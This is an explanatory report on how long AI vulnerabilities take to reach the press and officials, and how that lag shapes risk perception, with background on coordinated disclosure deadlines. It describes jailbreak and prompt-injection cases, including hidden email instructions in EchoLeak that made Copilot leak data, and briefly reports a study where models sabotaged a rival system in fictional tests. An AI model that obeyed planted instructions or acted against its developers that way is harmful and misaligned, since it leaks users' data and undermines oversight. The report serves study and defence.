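# The delay between practitioners' knowledge of AI vulnerabilities and public reporting, and its effect on risk perception

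## What counts as an AI vulnerability, and who learns of it when

An AI vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make an AI system violate the limits its developer or user intended. Hobbyists look for these weaknesses for fun, security researchers for money or reputation, and developers pay staff to find them before customers do. In this report, a "practitioner" is anyone who tests or breaks AI systems first-hand. Most journalists, officials and members of the public do not do this themselves and depend on practitioners to tell them about a weakness, so they may learn of it long after someone first showed that it could be exploited.

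That raises the questions of whether this delay exists, how long it is, and whether it changes anyone's judgment of how safe a model is. Even if the delay exists, it may not affect those judgments, because a weakness can stay out of the newspapers for a year and matter to almost nobody. Readers can also be left with a badly wrong idea of the danger when newspapers report a weakness overnight.

### How a chat model gets its safeguards, and why they fail

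Developers first train a chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text in an enormous collection of writing. The model learns a great deal of useful information this way, but also some that its developer would not want it to share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at helping with dangerous biology. Developers can remove some of this material before training, but filtering is expensive and error-prone, and the same page may have both harmful and legitimate uses.

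The developer then adds safeguards, including training the model to behave well. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and further training makes the well-rated kind more likely. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks on their own model and train it to handle them. Safeguards around the model can include filters that check what users type and what the model writes back, and sometimes monitors that check the model's reasoning before it answers.

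A chat model learns from examples to refuse certain requests, and nobody can look up exactly where that tendency stops. In ordinary software, such as a bank's program that rejects wrong passwords, an engineer wrote the rule and can read it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes two ways to get past a model's refusals. Some requests fall outside what the safety training covered but within what the model can interpret, so it doesn't recognise them as requests to refuse. This can happen with unfamiliar wording or a language that was rare in the training data. Other requests exploit a conflict between two things the model has learned, such as following instructions and declining harmful ones. Research from the Wharton business school, covered in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* in July 2026, suggests that many of the persuasion tactics that work on people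 may also work on models.

*Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes experiments with fictional scenarios in which a model could misbehave for its own ends, for instance by sabotaging a rival system. Training on good responses to very similar scenarios cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers added reasoning about the values at stake to those responses, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller and quite different dataset, in which the model advises users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. The tests involved no attacker, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks, but they suggest that a model can be trained on many good responses without learning where else they apply.

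A developer needs examples of a particular failure to train against it, so somebody has to find the failure first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a "cat and mouse" game in which developers update their models in response to newly discovered weaknesses and attackers look for new ones. One project crowdsourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

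Safeguards have improved, but unevenly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (UK government's AI Security Institute, December 2025) describes tests in which the institute's staff posed as attackers. They found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, in every system they had tested. This took an expert 10 minutes for one model, using a weakness that was already public, but more than seven hours and a new attack for another model released six months later.

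By July 2026 the security gap between the best models and the rest had widened. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same automated attacks on four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost an attacker more than $14,000. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and its headline figures assume an attacker without much skill, so the results don't prove that the two stronger models are secure. Still, "AI safeguards can be broken" now means very different things for different products. Some successful jailbreaks used components from public forums and code repositories, which FAR.AI estimated a person could find in about fifteen minutes.

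### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and failure modes

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI maths tutor with instructions never to reveal the final answer. If a pupil asks for a short story in which a teacher reads out the answers, and the tutor writes it, the pupil has jailbroken the tutor, even though the only harm is to the pupil's homework.

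In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a recipe page, but the page's owner has added a line in tiny print telling any AI reader to call this the best soup in France, and the summary does so. The attack works because the model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text and can mistake one for the other. NIST uses the term more broadly, to include "direct" prompt injection, in which the user types the instructions. The narrower meaning, text that someone plants in material the system will read, is more useful for questions about who knows what, because the victim may never see the planted instruction.

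A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong without an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a harmless example in which a user shows a model a haiku about a giraffe, and the model calls it lovely and striking without mentioning that the last line has six syllables instead of five. This is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it arises partly because human raters are a flawed guide to what is good for people. The same tendency can do a lot of damage in a conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality.

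The discovery of a failure mode such as sycophancy is hard to date, because thousands of users may run into it before anyone names it, and most of them will not think they have discovered anything. A jailbreak is easier to date because it usually has an author and often a timestamped post.

### A weakness is not an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A jailbreak that makes a model write convincing phishing emails is a weakness, and it leads to an incident when a criminal sends the emails and empties someone's bank account. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) makes much the same distinction between actual harms, which it calls incidents, and potential dangers, which it calls hazards.

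The field does not use these terms consistently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares 12 systems for reporting AI problems, defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers tend to use the first word and security professionals the second. The paper's umbrella term, "flaw", covers problems whether or not they involve an attacker or have caused harm so far. Its definition of "incident" also includes real-world events that only violated a policy, so a single rule-breaking answer might qualify even if it hurt nobody. Anyone who compares counts from two databases has to check which definitions each one uses.

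The distinction matters for reporting because an incident has a victim and a date, which give reporters a story, while a weakness that nobody has exploited may have neither. It also matters for severity, the amount of harm a weakness makes possible beyond what attackers could already do. Getting a model to answer a forbidden question does not establish severity. AISI cautions that, in its own results, the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

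### Who finds out, and in what order

Knowledge of an AI vulnerability often spreads differently from the simplest sequence, in which a hobbyist finds a weakness, the developer hears of it, a journalist writes about it, officials read the article, and then the public learns of it.

Much of the early activity was amateur and fairly open. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. When someone posts a jailbreak on social media, as Longpre and colleagues note many people do, the developer and journalists can learn of it on the same day. Professional testers do red teaming, a structured effort to find flaws by acting as an adversary would, and a developer that commissions it may hear the results long before any outsider does. An independent researcher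 may also tell the developer privately and delay publication until the flaw is fixed or an agreed deadline passes.

Officials, too, sometimes learn of vulnerabilities early. AISI is a government body whose staff jailbreak models themselves, in partnership with the companies, so some officials in London may know of a jailbreak that hasn't appeared on any forum. The rest of the government may not know of it, and the public is even less likely to. Because a civil servant's private knowledge doesn't inform anyone else, delay should be measured by when an official document appears.

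### Five dates and one lag

Five dates describe how knowledge of a weakness spreads. A case from spring 2025 shows how many of these dates a good public record contains. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, passes reports of security flaws to the companies concerned. After two people each reported a jailbreak that worked with almost the same wording on many chat services, the center published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

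| Date | What it marks | The 2025 case |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance among practitioners | The earliest known sign that someone had made the weakness work | Unknown, but no later than 6 March |
| Developer informed | A report reaches the developer, or its own staff find the weakness | 6 March for five companies, 18 March for Meta, 8 April for X |
| Fix deployed | The developer changes the model or the filters around it | No date given |
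| General press report | An outlet for general readers covers the weakness | Needs a separate search of news archives |
| Official document | A public body, or one acting for it, publishes a notice or decision | 25 April |

The reporting lag is the time from a weakness's first appearance among practitioners to the general press report or the official document, whichever comes earlier. The lag is zero if either comes out on the day the weakness first surfaces. In the 2025 case, at least 50 days passed before the official notice, but the lag was shorter if a newspaper reported the weakness sooner. The dates on which the developer heard of the weakness and deployed a fix are not used to calculate the lag, but they help to explain it, because a researcher may be waiting for a repair, or a developer may have known for weeks and done nothing.

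The missing fix date is a typical difficulty. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the CERT note, said various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But of the seven companies with entries in the note, only DeepSeek has a statement there. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability" and promised to keep improving its protections. It is also unclear whether the parties agreed on how much the finding mattered. Cullen considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many systems.

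The first of the five dates is the least certain, because a weakness may have surfaced earlier than the date a researcher finds. Shen and colleagues looked at the 20 largest servers listed under the keyword "ChatGPT" on Discord, a messaging platform whose servers people join by invitation, and found six with suitable channels. One website in their sample stopped updating in May 2023. Smaller servers, private messages, deleted posts and confidential tests inside companies leave little or nothing to find. If the true first date is earlier than the recorded one, the real lag is longer than the measured one. A researcher who misses an early newspaper article will instead overstate the lag. Understatement is probably more common, because news archives are much easier to search than chat servers that no longer exist.

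A fix date, where one exists, may also mark only a partial fix. Against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But the most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers changed one word in ten. OpenAI had blocked many particular wordings but left much of the underlying weakness in place.

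Sometimes a vulnerability remains unfixed even in a new model. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked on it without modification. Developers of open-weight models, which are trained models that anyone can download, also cannot patch the copies that other people already run.

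## Theories of why knowledge arrives late and how lateness misleads

Most of the theory relevant to the reporting lag predates chatbots. It comes from research on nuclear power, toxic waste and missiles, where a few people knew first-hand how well something worked and everyone else relied on what those people passed on. Applying it to jailbreaks requires some extrapolation.

### Which weaknesses become news

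Gatekeeping is the choice journalists and editors make about which stories to run when they lack the space or staff to cover them all. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), a paper about hazards such as reactors and waste sites, treats the news media as one of several "amplification stations", alongside scientists, public agencies, activist groups and people's friends. According to the paper, each station takes in only a fraction of the available information and alters the message before passing it on. The news media give disproportionate coverage to rare or dramatic risks. People also judge a message by its source, and may listen to an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates but doubt a press release from the nuclear industry.

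If AI news works the same way, the lag should depend on the kind of weakness and who found it. A jailbreak that makes a shop's chatbot swear at customers is funny and fits in a screenshot, so newspapers may report it the next day. If an anonymous teenager on a chat server finds a prompt injection that could leak a company's files, newspapers may ignore it until somebody loses files or a university publishes a paper. The date of the first article would then show when the weakness first harmed someone or gained a respected source, possibly months after practitioners knew about it.

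Some of the selection happens before a journalist hears anything. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of ethylene dibromide, a fumigant that the US Environmental Protection Agency acted on in 1984. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was worried about them, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical through the air. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard only about the tainted food and water. Similarly, a developer that tests its model mainly for help with biological weapons will have plenty to publish about biology but very little about other weaknesses, such as how easily the model reveals private messages.

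Gatekeeping is better at explaining whether a story runs than when it runs. An editor who rejects a story may never run it, and researchers can't calculate a lag for a weakness that no newspaper or official ever mentions, because the lag has no end date. An average over published cases therefore leaves out the weaknesses that journalists filtered most thoroughly. Gatekeepers are also easier to bypass than they were in 1988, because a hobbyist can post a jailbreak where reporters will see it.

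### Reasons to keep quiet

Journalists can't report a problem if the people who know about it don't tell them. An article in The New York Review of Books describes a problem with US nuclear missiles that stayed semi-secret for a decade. The missiles might land close together but around the wrong point, and nobody could be certain how far from the target that point would be. The test results were among the government's most classified secrets, so people who understood the problem had little freedom to discuss it.

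AI companies can get a similar result with an ordinary confidentiality agreement. A developer has a commercial reason not to publicize a flaw in its product, and also a respectable one, since publishing before a fix could help attackers. People who find flaws have their own reasons to keep quiet, criminals most of all. A hobbyist may keep a good jailbreak private because the developer would block it once it became known. A researcher may fear a ban or a lawsuit, or want a reward that requires silence.

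Many finders, however, want attention. Shen and colleagues could collect hundreds of jailbreak prompts because people had shared them. A security company that sells protection against prompt injection can win customers by publicising an attack, and perhaps more by making it sound frightening. These incentives should make the lag long when company testers or criminals find a weakness, and short when the finder is building a reputation.

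Researchers could test this explanation by comparing delays across types of finder, but finders who keep their discoveries secret leave no date to record. Researchers can also easily think of an incentive after the fact, whether the finder published or not. The explanation is useful only if it predicts who will stay silent and for how long, as economic models of disclosure timing try to do for ordinary software.

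### How a report becomes a sense of danger

Kasperson and colleagues developed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes provoke strong public reactions. The framework has two stages. In the first, information about a hazard passes through amplification stations, which strengthen some parts of the message and weaken others. In the second, people interpret what reaches them, discuss it with friends and colleagues, and act on it. Their actions have further effects, such as lost sales or new regulations, and people react to those too.

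Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation and less use of reactors worldwide. In another example, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%.

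Despite its name, the framework also covers attenuation, in which risks get too little attention. Its examples include radon in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which were well documented but drew relatively little public interest at the time. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) applies the framework to the opposite kind of hazard, where events that experts rate as minor can cause strong concern.

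Under this framework, people may take too little notice of an AI weakness while only specialists discuss it, then overreact when a dramatic article appears. As with the cheese, they may also blame the wrong producer. A headline about one jailbroken chatbot could reduce trust in all chatbots, although some are much harder to break. Later reassurance may not help much. Kasperson and colleagues quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them, and they doubt that even balanced coverage can cancel out a frightening message. A developer that fixes a weakness after the bad publicity may therefore get little credit.

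This framework is hard to test as a whole because it fits almost any outcome. A rise in concern counts as amplification and a fall as attenuation. The paper that proposed it calls it "fledgling" and leaves open whether a full theory could ever predict the public's response to a new risk. Parts of it can be tested, though. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which perceived risk was amplified as a message passed along a chain of people.

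The paper also rejects the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts, because it counts social reactions as part of the risk. On that view, it is hard to say that late news misleads anyone. But whether a particular jailbreak still works on a particular model is a factual question, and a reader who gets the answer wrong is mistaken on any view of risk.

#### Signal value

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the paper, had argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that well-intended safety policies may fail if officials don't understand how people think about risk. His research contributed the idea of signal value, which is what an event seems to reveal about future dangers. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics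 laboratory can cause great concern if people conclude that nobody has the technology under control.

A jailbreak should therefore cause more alarm when it suggests that the developer doesn't understand its own model. The delay may add to the alarm. If a newspaper reveals that a company knew about a jailbreak for three months, readers learn about the weakness and the silence at the same time, and the silence may bother them more. Kasperson and colleagues list officials resigning on grounds of conscience as an event that leads people to think the managers are hiding something. A three-month silence could give the same impression even if the company spent the time on a fix.

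Signal value should also fall as jailbreaks become familiar. The hundredth article about a jailbroken chatbot may cause as little public alarm as a train crash, even if the jailbreak it describes is far more severe than the first.

Explanations based on an event's signal value are difficult to test if the only measure of signal value is how alarmed people became, because the reasoning is then circular. A fair test would ask one group what a weakness implies about the developer's control of its model, and use their answers to predict the reactions of a different group.

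#### Availability

People also judge risks by what they remember. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter. But it is easier to think of words that start with K, such as "kitchen", than words with K as the third letter, such as "bike", and 105 of the participants chose first for most of the letters. The median guess was that each letter appeared twice as often first as third.

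Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people cannot count instances of an event, they try to imagine how it might come about. If no plausible story comes to mind, they consider the event very unlikely. One compelling story can make it seem probable and make other stories harder to think of.

News coverage supplies many of the examples that people remember. The Read the Sequences essay *Availability* summarises a 1978 study in which participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that murder was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as murder. Greater coverage of murders is an obvious explanation, but not the only possible one.

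Before the first article about prompt injection, most readers are likely to underestimate the danger because they have no example of it and would struggle to imagine one. After a vivid article, they may overestimate that danger and continue to ignore duller ones. Practitioners who break chatbots every weekend can remember dozens of successes, so they may also overestimate how often criminals manage the same thing or how much they gain from it. A difference between practitioners' and the public's estimates of risk therefore doesn't prove that the public is wrong.

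Tversky and Kahneman's experiments used letters, word lists and arithmetic puzzles, which have correct answers to compare people's judgments with. They accept that ease of recall is often a reasonable guide, since common things are usually easier to remember. Their discussion of real dangers is more speculative and appeals to the reader's own experience of feeling temporarily less safe after passing an overturned car. If an article about a jailbreak works the same way, its effect may be gone in a week. Surveys and experiments about AI are needed to measure how large the effect is and how long it lasts.

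### Why people close to a technology may trust it less

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people came to believe claims about the accuracy of nuclear missiles. His book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) introduced the "certainty trough", a curve showing how uncertain people are at different distances from the making of a technology. Uncertainty is fairly high among those who build and test it, because they know how much depends on judgment. It is lowest among committed users and managers, who rely on the results without producing them. It is high again among outsiders who distrust the institutions involved or prefer a rival technology.

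*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) gives examples of doubt among the people closest to a technology and confidence among those further away. Designers of nuclear weapons stressed in interviews that their knowledge of how the weapons would behave depended on human judgment, even though the technology was well established. The press was less cautious about VIPER, a microchip from the British Ministry of Defence whose developers had tried to prove mathematically that its design was correct. Newspapers and magazines praised it as free of design faults, and a businessman invested much of his small firm's capital in the technology. Computer scientists then sharply criticised the claim of proof, sales were disappointing, and the businessman sued.

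For AI, the certainty trough predicts that people who test safeguards will have more doubts about them than a company that has built its customer service around a chatbot. UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, although trusting an answer is different from trusting a safeguard. The delay would matter most for committed users, who are confident and might act differently if they knew about the weakness. People who already distrust AI companies will not take a lack of reports as a sign of safety, so the delay can't have given them much false reassurance.

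Confidence can also increase the danger. MacKenzie argues that overconfidence in computer systems seems to have been a major factor in accidents, while a healthy respect for the dangers helps keep a technology safe. A company that thinks its AI assistant is immune to prompt injection may give it access to the payroll. If news of the weakness arrives a month later, the company will have both misjudged its risk and increased it.

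The certainty trough is based on the assumption that the people who make a technology are the best judges of it. Lahsen challenged this after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the scientists they work with. Several groups contributed to each model, so it was hard to separate producers from users. Modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting a model's shortcomings. The same objection applies to AI. A hobbyist who has never trained a model may find a weakness that the developer missed, and an engineer who spent a year on a filter may not be the best judge of whether it works. Practitioners differ widely in how closely they are involved in making a model, so there is no reason to expect them all to have the same doubts.

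### An invented example of the two errors

Suppose a hobbyist discovers a jailbreak for a popular chatbot on day 0. The developer fixes it completely on day 60. A newspaper reports the jailbreak on day 90 and never reports the fix. Suppose also that readers think the chatbot is secure until they see the article, and vulnerable from then on.

Over 180 days, readers are falsely reassured for the first 60, while the jailbreak works and they don't know about it. For the next 30 days they are right not to worry, but only by luck, because the developer has fixed a problem they never heard of. For the last 90 days they are falsely alarmed about a weakness that no longer exists.

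If the newspaper publishes on day 7 instead, false reassurance shrinks to 7 days, and readers are correctly worried for the next 53. But false alarm grows from 90 days to 120, because it now runs from the fix on day 60 until day 180.

| When the newspaper reports | False reassurance | False alarm | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak on day 90, fix never | 60 days | 90 days | 30 days |
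| Jailbreak on day 60, fix never | 60 days | 120 days | 0 days |
| Jailbreak on day 7, fix never | 7 days | 120 days | 53 days |
| Jailbreak on day 7, fix on day 67 | 7 days | 7 days | 166 days |

Late news can therefore produce both kinds of error, and faster news alone does not prevent them and sometimes makes matters worse. Moving the article from day 90 to day 60 leaves readers wrong every day, because they start worrying just as the reason to worry disappears. If the fix goes unreported, the article has to appear before day 30 for readers to be wrong on fewer days than with the day-90 article. Reporting the fix a week after it happens helps far more, cutting false alarm from 120 days to 7.

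In reality the fix may be only partial, as OpenAI's was in November 2023, in which case readers who stay worried are partly right. Readers may also forget the article long before day 180, which would shorten the false alarm even if nobody corrected it.

Some days of delay also do more harm than others. A month of needless worry about a chatbot that writes birthday poems does little harm, but a single day of false reassurance about a system that lives depend on can be disastrous. MacKenzie recounts how an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, after a Patriot defence battery's radar failed to track it. Investigators pointed to a tiny error in how the software represented time. Engineers had already found the error, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

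## How software security decides when to publish a flaw

Security researchers and software companies have argued for decades about how long a known flaw should stay secret. Most now accept a compromise in which the finder tells the company privately and someone sets a date for publishing the details. Designers of AI reporting schemes often borrow from this practice. It also produces dated public records, which jailbreaks often lack.

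### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which published the 2025 jailbreak note, opened in 1988. In its early years it passed reports of flaws to the vendor, the company that makes the software, and usually published nothing until a fix was ready. Vendors had no deadline, so a flaw could go unfixed for as long as the vendor put other work first.

From 1993, frustrated researchers could post what they knew about flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Many practised full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw's complete technical details immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Its defenders argued that criminals often knew about the flaw already, and that vendors worked fastest when embarrassed. Critics replied that posting a working attack also gave it to people who could never have devised one.

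Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a flaw privately first, then publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC adopted a version of this policy in October 2000, announcing on Bugtraq that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not a patch was available, except in unusual circumstances (CERT/CC, 2000).

Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that the 45-day wait helped "the bad guys", who don't need that long. But he conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, credited the new policy to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure.

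### The deadlines in December 2026

CERT/CC still uses a 45-day deadline for publishing flaws. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says it may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC says that people who see no responsible way to publish a flaw often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act. A deadline therefore also gives people who find flaws a reason to wait before going public.

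Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has long given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Since 2021 it has waited up to 30 days more after a patch comes out, so that users have time to install it. In July 2025 it added an early notice, published about a week after it reports a flaw to the vendor. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) lists the notice's contents as the vendor's name, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), announcing the change for Project Zero, explained that a fix often has to pass through more than one company before it reaches users. A chipmaker may send a patch to a phone company that takes months to include it in an update, and the phone's owner is unprotected until that update is installed.

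On 13 November 2026 Project Zero stopped waiting an extra 30 days after a patch to publish a flaw's details. Previously, if a flaw was patched on day 47, it would publish the details on day 77, and if a flaw was patched on day 90, it would publish them on day 120. Now it publishes both on day 90. Details of quickly patched flaws therefore come out slightly later than before for now, but the deadline will soon get shorter for everyone.

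| Who sets the deadline | Normal wait now | Announced change | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None known | Usually shorter |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic, for flaws it finds in other people's software | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest, from 1 January 2027 | 7 days |

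AI is the reason for both changes. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers have similar tools. Attackers can also use a language model to work out almost immediately what a patch repairs, so withholding the details for another month protects few people. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes a similar argument and reports that different finders are increasingly discovering the same flaw. Neither source gives the rate of these duplicate discoveries, although the best length for a deadline depends heavily on it.

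They disagree about whether more severe flaws should have shorter deadlines. Anthropic allows less time for dangerous flaws. Silvanovich thinks severity is a poor guide to when to disclose a flaw, because it affects how much harm the flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. CERT/CC argues that a deadline below 45 days "won't realistically help", since large organisations already struggle to meet 45 days.

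### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made photo lets a stranger take over a popular messaging app. She writes to the vendor's security team explaining how to reproduce the attack. If nobody answers, she can ask CERT/CC to help.

The next step is triage, in which engineers repeat the attack and decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is, and who should fix it. CERT/CC does its own triage on the reports it receives. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it may turn down a valid report because the severity is low or its staff are busy. If it accepts the case, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to make contact, or on another date it negotiates with the reporter.

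The flaw then gets a unique identifier, made up of a year and a number, on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public list that CISA sponsors. Many large vendors can assign identifiers for their own products. CERT/CC assigns one when no affected vendor has that authority, when a vendor declines to use it, or when several vendors share a flaw and it is unclear who should assign the identifier.

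Someone, usually the vendor, also scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the basic score depends on eight questions. Four are about how hard the attack is: whether it works over the internet, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether the victim has to do anything. The fifth is whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. The last three are how far the attack exposes private data, alters data, or stops the system from working. A score of 9 or more counts as critical.

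Ideally, the vendor then releases a patch and an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and how to get the fix. CERT/CC may publish its own note. The identifier goes onto the CVE list. In CERT/CC's description of the process, the last step is an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. A newspaper can report the flaw any time after the advisory, or earlier if somebody leaks it.

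A journalist with no hacking experience can report that a flaw with a given CVE identifier scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and name the vendor that confirmed it. Two newspapers that cite the same identifier are discussing the same flaw. Officials can also cite identifiers in orders. In 2021, CISA began listing by CVE identifier the flaws that attackers were known to be using, with deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix them. A jailbreak usually has only a nickname, which several jailbreaks may share.

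An identifier does not guarantee that a flaw will get attention, however. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new identifiers for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Both counts average more than 300 a day. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of listed flaws, and that share has stayed stable.

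Scores alone don't pick out that 1.4%. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that companies also need to know whether anybody is exploiting a flaw and whether their own systems are exposed. In September, CISA set out a plan to improve CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). The public record of software flaws is now excellent, but it is too long for anyone, including journalists, to read in full.

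### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Economists have modelled the deadline as a game between a vendor and a public body that wants to minimise harm to society. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, the vendor usually takes longer over a patch than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the harm from attacks. The public body can correct this by shortening the period of secrecy. Giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch. These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, so data are needed to show whether real vendors respond to a shorter period.

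*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) compared how quickly vendors patched public flaws and flaws that only the vendor knew about. The flaws dated from the early 2000s, and some became public while the vendor was still working on them. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source companies.

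Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-examined the raw data and found the opposite, with public flaws staying unpatched for longer than private ones. One possible explanation is that researchers tend to report the most severe flaws privately and vendors fix those first, so a fair comparison has to adjust for severity. After a rough adjustment, the post concluded that private reporting lengthened the wait for a patch by 35%, or 63% in a revised version, but warned that the first model fitted the data very poorly.

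A bigger problem with the 35% is that the calculation seems to show private reports getting faster patches, the opposite of the blog's conclusion. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and the averaged coefficient for private reporting was positive. This doesn't overturn the 2010 finding, which came from a more careful model, but it is a reason not to cite the blog as confirmation.

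Schoen (2022) reports that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws found by Project Zero in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw exceeded its deadline that year, although 14% needed a 14-day grace period. These figures have no comparison group, so they don't show whether vendors became faster at fixing all flaws or prioritized Project Zero's reports. When Project Zero consulted vendors about its 2026 policy, some warned that a very tight deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported ahead of more severe ones.

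Anyone deciding when to publish a flaw also has to weigh faster patches against the attacks that publication helps to cause. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 empirical study, compares full disclosure of flaws by researchers with more limited disclosure. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. The effect was stronger when many other flaws were being reported, perhaps because defenders were busy, and this is worrying in a year with 100,000 reported flaws.

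Patches can also cause attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching an unpublished flaw led to a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined, while patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. Attackers were apparently learning about secret flaws from the patches, something language models have since made easy.

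On balance, the evidence favours a deadline over indefinite secrecy, but it doesn't show how long the deadline should be. That conclusion also depends on the vendor being able to produce a patch under pressure and on users being safe once they install it, and neither is certain for a chat model.

### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a CVE number

Some AI vulnerabilities fit the software process quite well. In January 2025 researchers at the startup Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they called EchoLeak. Copilot is an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents to answer its employees' questions. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and pass confidential material to the outsider, without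 the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June it published the identifier CVE-2025-32711 with a severity score of 9.3 and said no customers had been affected. Aim published its findings and Fortune covered them the same day.

The score shows how comfortably EchoLeak fitted a system designed for ordinary software. The attack worked over the internet, was easy to carry out, and needed neither an account nor any action by the victim. CVSS multiplies the weights for those four answers by 8.22:

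8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

A high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of data integrity added about 4.7. The formula then multiplied the sum by 1.08 because the damage spread beyond the faulty component, and rounded the result up to 9.3.

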